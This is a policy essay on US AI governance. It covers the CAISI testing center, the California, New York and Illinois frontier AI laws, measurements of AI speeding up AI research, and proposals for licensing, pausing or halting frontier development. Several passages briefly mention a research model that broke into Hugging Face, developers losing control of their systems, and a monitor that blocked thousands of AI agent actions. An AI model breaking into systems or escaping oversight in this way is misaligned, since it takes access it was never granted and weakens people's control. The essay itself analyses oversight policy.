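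In February 2025, Axios reported that NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs and that the cuts would gut the AI Safety Institute. Young offices are especially vulnerable to such cuts because so many of their staff are recent hires. The institute survived, and in June Commerce Secretary Lutnick dropped "safety" from its name, calling it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Its main work stayed about the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*.

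By May 2026 the center had done more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that those three companies had just signed agreements and that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs. All five leading American developers were now letting the government test models before release. This is the kind of progress the argument predicts. An agency with the power to block releases would not first have to work out how to get access to a model or what to do with it.

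The center has been much less successful at keeping leaders. In April, officials pushed out a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. He had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the White House was reportedly concerned about his Anthropic ties. Burns had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job, and other experts will remember that if the government tries to recruit them. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned on July 21 after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

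The center changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that in October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that two former officials said in November that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. Some people think this could bring the center more influence and money. Critics worry that officials will soften its findings to suit the industry, and the history of the Atomic Energy Commission supports that worry.

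The center already has a mixed mission. In June, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reported that NIST wanted more money for the center both to test models for cyber and biological threats and to speed up the adoption of American AI around the world.

The center has paused its public reports on particular models, and outsiders need those reports to judge whether its tests are any good. The Associated Press slightly overstated this when it reported that the center has stopped publishing its research. NIST's news page lists recent guidance from the center on responding to incidents during training and evaluation, the stage at which the 2026 break-ins happened.

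### Thirty people and ten million dollars

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the center had roughly 30 staff in July 2026. It is unlikely to have grown much since, as NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed six teams on September 30 and said none was hiring.

Sources give different budgets for CAISI because they count different things. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which House members ask for more money, gives the amount that Congress set aside. The Institute for Progress adds half of the $10 million loan that the center received for two years from a government technology fund.

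| Annual amount | What it is |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's allocation for fiscal 2026 |
| $15 million | The same, plus half of the loan |
| $26 million | The Institute for Progress's estimate for a basic version of the center |
| $28 million | The administration's request for fiscal 2027 |
| About $80 million | The British institute's budget, going by the Associated Press' comparison |
| $84 million | The Institute for Progress's estimate for everything the administration has asked the center to do |

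The Institute for Progress puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $10 million pays for about 29 people, with nothing left for computing power. By comparison, Carpenter and Ezell cite a figure of more than 60,000 bank examiners in American government agencies.

Legal authority matters as well as money. Kelsey was one of fewer than a dozen full-time physicians reviewing drugs when the thalidomide application arrived, but she could hold up a drug because companies had to apply to the FDA and wait. The testing center has a larger staff, but companies work with it voluntarily, and its staff cannot stop a release.

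No law establishes the center. A House committee approved a bill in June that would do so, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's text (House Science Committee, 2026) would require the commerce secretary to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST. The bill faces the same January 3 deadline as the other pending bills.

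Rasser wants Congress to go further and give the center's leaders fixed terms and the center itself protected funding. A fixed term might have kept Burns in the post. Protected funding is harder to promise, since a later Congress can withdraw it, as happened to the Office of Technology Assessment.

### What three states have added

Layering is easier to see in state law. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all apply to large frontier developers, and each adds something.

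| Law | Start | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports within 15 days |
| New York | January 1, 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours and a state office to oversee developers |
| Illinois | Start of 2027 | Annual independent audits, beginning in 2028 |

The reporting deadlines come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's main contribution is written evidence of what developers plan to do about safety. Before SB 53, a developer could keep its safety plans private or drop them quietly. Now the state can compare what a company does with what it published, and an employee who reports a difference has some legal protection.

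New York is adding an office that will specialize in AI developers. California sends companies' risk summaries to its emergency services office, which also handles wildfires and earthquakes. If New York's office hires well, it could be the first state body where someone reads these documents full time and learns to tell serious ones from superficial ones. It will also hear about incidents much sooner than California's office does.

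Illinois adds outside checking with a law signed in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says it is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The Associated Press notes that developers can currently limit the access of the evaluation firms they hire, or stop using them, but those covered by the Illinois law will have to let somebody audit them every year. The law should also create steady work for auditors, whose profession hardly exists today but could have several years' experience by the early 2030s.

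None of the three states makes a developer wait for approval. But a fairly short amendment could turn an audit requirement into a permission rule by forbidding release until an auditor has certified the model. Legislators would still need a standard for the auditor to apply, and the audits might help them write one by showing what developers can realistically prove.

The states have also copied from one another, which is how layering usually spreads. New York amended its law to bring it closer to California's, so a company can reuse much of its paperwork for both. But the states may all copy the same weak points, and Congress could override all three laws at once.

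### Pahlka's objection

Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer, doubts that rules produce capable institutions. In *Testimony*, Pahlka (2024) told a Senate committee that Congress could significantly constrain agencies' use of AI and still get the bad outcomes it wanted to prevent. She argued that outcomes depend more on whether agencies have people who understand the technology and enough freedom to use their judgment.

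Her best example comes from software for GPS satellites. The team couldn't finish the software because one component broke it, and everyone wrongly believed that the law required that component. In 1996 Congress had told the White House's budget office to give agencies general guidance on making systems work together. The guidance mentioned the component as an illustration. Officials lower down turned the illustration into a recommendation and then into a requirement, because following a rule was safer for them than questioning it. The software was years late and billions of dollars over budget.

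The same thing could easily happen with OMB's rules for high-impact AI. A benefits agency could complete every form for its fraud detector, get the manager's signature and still have nobody who notices that the software mostly flags people with irregular working hours. Pahlka warned that agencies would follow all the guidance when buying AI tools without understanding the problem they were trying to solve. When the Biden administration required audits for unequal treatment, most of the agencies that filed plans lacked the data to do them.

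Extra rules can also protect a bad status quo. Pahlka pointed out that one in six food stamp eligibility decisions was wrong in substance, and 44% were wrong if you count procedural errors. Slow approval of better software would leave people facing those error rates for longer. This argument holds only if the new software is better, which someone has to test.

She disputes the premise that modest rules build capacity. She agrees that government needs skilled staff, but she thinks a new rule often uses up the few it has. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which had principles and a long plan but too few people to carry them out, fits her description.

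The FDA's history suggests that some types of rules build more expertise than others. The 1938 act created a job that only trained reviewers could do, because someone had to read each application and decide whether the evidence was good enough. A rule that requires an agency to document its own compliance creates work for people who are good at paperwork. The federal testing center and New York's new office therefore look more useful for building expertise than another mandatory form.

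Even then, the government would have to hire the staff, and Pahlka said that bringing in a technologist could easily take nine months or longer. For 90% of federal jobs open to the public, agencies relied on a personnel officer reading résumés and on applicants rating their own skills, and about half of hiring attempts failed. The Institute for Progress points out that its $84 million budget for the testing center is roughly the price of one F-35 fighter. Congress could provide that much quickly, but under the hiring system Pahlka described, most of the new jobs would still be unfilled many months later.

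## Whether those institutions would come in time, and the stronger measures proposed

Two of the three state laws on frontier AI have yet to take effect, and Illinois's audits won't begin until 2028. American drug regulators gained experience enforcing a weak rule for 24 years before Congress passed a strong one. If AI needs strong rules much sooner than that, the institution-building argument may fail even if it correctly describes how institutions grow.

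The sponsors of the three state laws share this worry, even though they have the most reason to promote those laws. In September 2026, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* that AI would probably advance faster than government could act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello.

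### How fast AI is improving

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

The share of work done by Claude doesn't show how much faster the work gets done, because staff could hand a quarter of their tasks to Claude and spend the time saved checking the results. In an investigation of Anthropic published in November, METR measured speed more directly. It found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports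 that the figure was 1.9 on benchmarks alone, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR credited about 80% of the speed-up to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the benchmarks use tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, to keep it from competitors, so readers have to trust METR on many points. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but developers give it access to their models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports.

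Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion in October, when its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant overall speed-up in its research from AI. The company surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists and tracked its models on 92 tests. According to a Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), the resulting index rose by 0.091 points per month before April 1 and by 0.118 points per month afterwards. That 30% increase was not statistically significant, so Google could not rule out chance, but it did not show that the pace was steady either. A real speed-up of 30% would fall at the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic, though the two companies use different tests.

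DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said at the end of November that progress had sped up because AI was helping to build its successors, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). He was talking to a newspaper about new products, so the October figures deserve more weight. OpenAI's results fall somewhere in between. Its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) still describes humans as central to the work.

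Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution by AI agents to one of the Millennium problems. Todd had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, and they had reached 94% by September. But Todd chose which forecasts to score, and many of them concern benchmarks. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

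Company leaders' predictions came closest. Todd suggests that what they predicted for the next six months usually took between six and 18 months. In October, specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the firm Gladstone AI that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its successors without human help, would start in 3 to 12 months. Multiplying that range by one to three, based on Todd's estimate, gives a start between January 2027 and October 2029. This is only a rough guide, since Todd's estimate was about executives' predictions, not specialists'.

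Illinois's first audits fall inside that period. If METR's estimate holds, Anthropic will make as much progress in the 13 months before January 2028 as it would have made in about 26 months at the old rate. At the ends of METR's range, the equivalent would be 17 or 39 months.

### What could be ready in time

Defenders can reply that nobody knows when the crisis will come. Suppose, for illustration, that an office started now has a 60% chance of becoming competent in time to help. Starting it two years later would lower that chance. Short timelines are therefore a reason to hurry, unless the modest rule takes up the time of people who would otherwise be working on a stronger one.

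The parts of an institution also take different amounts of time to build. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, it had the power to act quickly but no published standard or evidence. A small group of good testers could supply part of what was missing in a year or two. After all, the federal testing center had arrangements with all five leading developers about two and a half years after it was founded.

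The stronger measures would also take time. Congress would have to pass a law to create a licensing agency, the agency would have to hire staff, and a treaty would require other countries to agree. Critics who think the crisis will come in 2027 have a good argument that Illinois's audits would come too late to rely on, but the same argument applies to most of their own proposals.

### Weak rules that block strong ones

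A modest rule might also make a stronger one less likely. Once legislators have passed an AI law, they can tell voters that they have dealt with the problem, and companies can point out that they already comply. The White House accord may be an example. Six companies signed it 17 days after Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* notes that the accord followed both his warning and OpenAI's break-in. If the accord convinced some members of Congress that a law could wait, it did harm, but nobody can know how they would have acted without it.

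The public does not seem satisfied so far. In September, CBS News reported polling in which nearly two-thirds of Americans thought government policy would probably not make sure that people use AI appropriately. California's law and the June executive order were already in force, although most respondents had probably never heard of either. The state sponsors also wanted more, and people who work on a weak rule often become its best-informed critics because they learn where it falls short.

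A weak rule can also block a strong one more directly. If Congress passed a mild law that overrode state laws, Illinois would lose its audits before the first one took place. Congress can avoid this by making the federal law a minimum that states may exceed. Even without such a conflict, the wait for a stronger law can be long. After the first weak federal drug law, 32 years passed before the next one.

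### Rules that the next president can cancel

President Trump ended NSM-25 with a signature, and a later president could end its replacement or the secret framework for reviewing models the same way. This weakens the rules even while they are in force, because a developer has little reason to reorganize its research around an order that the next president might revoke in 2029.

Staff and knowledge can outlast the order that brought them together. The testing center continued its main work through a change of president, two changes of name and the loss of two directors in four months. That owed a lot to luck, and most reformers would rather establish such a body by statute, which only another statute can repeal.

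*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, proposes that Congress turn the testing center into a permanent agency, preferably outside the Commerce Department. Commissioners from both parties would run it and serve staggered terms, so that no president could replace them all at once. This works only if the president can't fire them at will. Fees from developers could help pay for the agency, as drug companies' fees do for the FDA.

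The fees are meant to protect the agency from the kind of funding cut that ended the Office of Technology Assessment. An agency funded by developers' fees will be less exposed to a hostile budget committee, but it will also have a reason to keep those developers in business. Historically, statutes have tended to protect an agency's legal powers better than its funding or independence.

### Automatic triggers

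Congress could also pass a law with an automatic trigger, so that stricter duties begin without another vote when some measurement passes a limit. For example, a developer could be required to get permits for its research facilities once AI leads half of its research. This would help with the timing objection, because the rules would tighten as fast as the technology advanced. It would also help with the worry about weak rules, because the stronger rule would already be law.

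Choosing what to measure is difficult. Many proposals set a threshold for the computation used to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain why such thresholds go out of date. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Around the same time, OpenAI released o1, which got better results by reasoning for longer before it answered. A small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet its training almost certainly used too little computation for the bill to cover it.

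Even counting the operations is hard. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include failed training runs, or the computation it used to generate training data. If a large model produces a much more efficient design, should the law cover a small model that uses it? A legislature could answer these questions, but it would have to revise the answers often, and companies could plan their training to stay just under the limit.

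Measuring the pace of research avoids some of this. Suppose a law imposed new duties once a developer's models improved 1.5 times as fast as before. By the benchmark figures above, it would have applied to Anthropic, at 1.9, but not to Google, at 1.3. The lower end of Anthropic's confidence interval is 1.5, so the law would have to specify whether the estimate or its lower limit counts. A trigger set at 50% AI-led research might apply very soon. Anthropic would reach it around February 2027 if its figure kept rising in a straight line. The company could delay this by recording more AI-led work as collaboration, unless outsiders checked the records.

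The closest real-world evidence comes from companies' own safety policies, and it isn't encouraging. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic has apparently already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy. Several outside experts believe that the Hugging Face break-in may have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's policy, at which the company has promised to pause development until it has better controls. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, OpenAI has not confirmed whether it did, and a pause is hardly automatic if the company that would have to stop also decides whether the threshold has been reached.

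*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for pausing after bad test results, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Agreement in principle is easy to find, but it is hard to decide how dangerous a capability must be to justify a pause.

### Emergency powers prepared in advance

Congress could also create an emergency power before anyone needs it. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would do this for shutdowns, and ControlAI proposes letting an expert board order the shutdown of a dangerous model. Nobody has used a power like this against an AI system, so there is no record of how well it works.

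Lacking a power made for the purpose, the government used export controls in June. They were meant to cut off foreigners but cut off everyone. With a purpose-made power, officials could have named the dangerous ability, set an end date, told the company which judge would hear an appeal, and rehearsed beforehand. This is decent evidence that improvised powers work badly, but it doesn't show that officials would use a well-drafted one when it mattered.

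### Licenses for training and computing power

ControlAI proposes three kinds of license. A developer would need a training license for any model that takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and would have to present plans for managing the model's risks and shutting it down. Data centers able to do more than 10¹⁷ operations a second would need a compute license, which would require them to track their hardware and know who their customers are. Anyone building a product on a licensed model would need an application license that names the product's purpose. Products similar to ones already licensed would get automatic approval.

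A data center at the 10¹⁷ limit would need 10⁸ seconds, or about three years at full speed, to train a model at the 10²⁵ limit. The compute license would therefore apply to centers far too small to train a frontier model quickly, which would make it harder to split a secret training run among several of them. But a great many organizations would need a license, because roughly a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips can do 10¹⁷ operations a second, and some universities own more than that.

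These licenses would have covered the research model that broke into Hugging Face, which would not have gone through any release review. The application license would also cover a model that passes a review and is later put to a riskier use. But most of the licensing scheme still depends on the kind of computation limit that Ball and Ramakrishnan criticize, and as training costs fall, that limit will apply to more and more ordinary models.

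ControlAI would also prohibit certain abilities at any size. AI must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks, reach outside systems in ways the regulator considers unsafe, or improve other AI systems. The last of these would outlaw a large part of what the leading developers do now. At Google DeepMind, AI already writes more than 75% of production code. Representative Ro Khanna announced a bill in September to ban self-improving AI, so the idea has some political support, but a legislator would have to draw a line between an AI that fixes a bug in training software and one that designs its successor. (One of ControlAI's other prohibitions contains a slip and, read literally, allows only systems for which nobody can make a case that they are safe.)

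### An international halt

Some critics want to prohibit superintelligence rather than have a regulator approve it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 50,000 people had signed the call by the time CAIS published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

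The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted an international agreement that would put a halt into practice. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model. Because members would not trust one another, they would track AI chips and verify how the chips are used. They would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, since better methods let a developer do more with less computing power. The agreement would let people keep using today's AI.

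Inspectors enforcing the halt would only have to find the chips and measure the computation. Under licensing, they would have to decide whether a model is dangerous, which is what current tests do worst. The halt would also bind foreign competitors, which an American license can't do.

Everyone would give up the benefits of better models, including in medicine and mathematics, while the halt lasted. Checking research is also much harder than checking chips, because a new training method can be described in an email. The agreement would also need a president's support, and President Trump disagreed even with Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown.

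### The employees' statement on pacing

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a much milder request. In their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The signatories, who included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

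The signatories want the tools because a company that slows down alone loses customers to its competitors, and one that carries on while the others slow down can gain. They are right about these incentives. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording, and that Sam Altman had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials. A skeptic could say that a company risks little by supporting a slowdown that depends on everyone else, but a company that wanted to look responsible could have signed something vaguer.

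The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic made a similar case in June for an option to slow or pause development. In September, Amodei went further and asked the industry to slow down, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. METR's data, which run to October, show Anthropic speeding up. This shows how little such calls achieve without an agreement, though it isn't exactly hypocrisy, because Amodei wanted a joint slowdown.

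The statement does not explain how pacing would work. The state sponsors propose a plan that developers negotiate together and third parties can verify. As a hypothetical example, developers could agree to spend at least 20% of their research computing power on safety. Anthropic spent about 6% in a sample week in July. Outside evaluators would need access to check this, and in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to embed some from several organizations. They would have a lot of activity to review. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, and its monitor blocked roughly 20,000 of their actions over the month.

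Rivals that agree to slow their products may also run into antitrust law, so Congress might have to give them permission to cooperate.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing. They estimate that five to ten American companies build frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars each. Regulators similarly supervise banks and insurers as companies, because financial products change too quickly to write a rule for each one.

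A covered company would have duties for everything it does, including work on models it never releases. Regulators could ask how it protects secret training methods, or how it watches for employees who might sabotage its safety systems. This would cover the months before release far better than requiring approval for each model, and no one would have to count computing operations.

However, a spending threshold only determines whom to regulate. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open how strict the duties should be, so a company might have to publish a report, or it might need permission to train a model. A small company that copied a frontier model cheaply could also stay below the threshold.

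They think the main purpose of such a law, at least for now, is to help the public and policymakers understand the risks before clearly dangerous properties appear. This is close to the institution-building argument, but they are more careful than most of its defenders about what the institution should look at.

### Resilience in place of restriction

The 2023 essay *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* recommends dealing with security risks openly and having many academics, companies and nonprofits build and evaluate advanced models. Taken further, this approach means accepting that dangerous abilities will spread and reducing their harm by fixing software and securing laboratories.

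Resilience protects against foreign, stolen and old models, which is its great advantage over any license. It is much weaker when a developer loses control of its own system, because an AI that outperforms human hackers may find flaws that nobody has fixed. It also does little to stop a government from using obedient software against its opponents.

Repairs need oversight, although people sometimes present them as the option without regulators. Voluntary repairs tend to stop when the money runs out. Someone has to check whether a water utility installed its fixes, and a legislature may have to require it to install them.

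### The four questions

| Proposal | Does it cover the dangerous act? | Can anyone recognize the danger? | Would the approver refuse? | Would a refusal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's licenses | Training, testing and release above the limits | Only with better tests than today's | Commissioners are fairly independent but may depend on fees | Not abroad |
| International halt | Large training runs and some research | Inspectors measure computing power instead | The ban is the default | If the US and China both enforce it |
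| Pacing | Automated AI research, on terms nobody has agreed | Evaluators inside companies could help | No approver yet | If every leading developer takes part |
| Company-based regulation | Everything a large developer does | Regulators see procedures as well as models | Depends on the duties | Not for small or foreign developers |
| Resilience | Misuse, whoever made the model | Someone has to find the weak points | Nothing to refuse | Works without a refusal |

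None of these proposals focuses on abuse of state power, and the first two could make it worse. An agency that knows where every large group of chips is and who rents it would be very useful to a malicious president.

Most of the proposals need the same people. Licenses, the halt and pacing all depend on inspectors who can enter a data center and tell what its machines are doing. Licenses and company-based regulation need testers who understand frontier models, and pacing would probably need them too. Each restriction also needs a legal power to demand records and a court to hear objections. Resilience needs fewer of these people and powers, so its supporters can oppose building a licensing agency without contradicting themselves.

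Supporters of licenses or a halt can't consistently dismiss institution-building, because a treaty signed next year would fail if nobody knew how to verify it. But they can reasonably reject the idea that any modest rule would build the institutions needed. An official who has spent five years filing impact assessments for benefits software has learned very little about inspecting chips. Defenders of modest rules would have a better case if they chose rules based on the skills officials would learn from enforcing them, starting with a permit that requires regular inspections of the facilities where developers test their most dangerous models.
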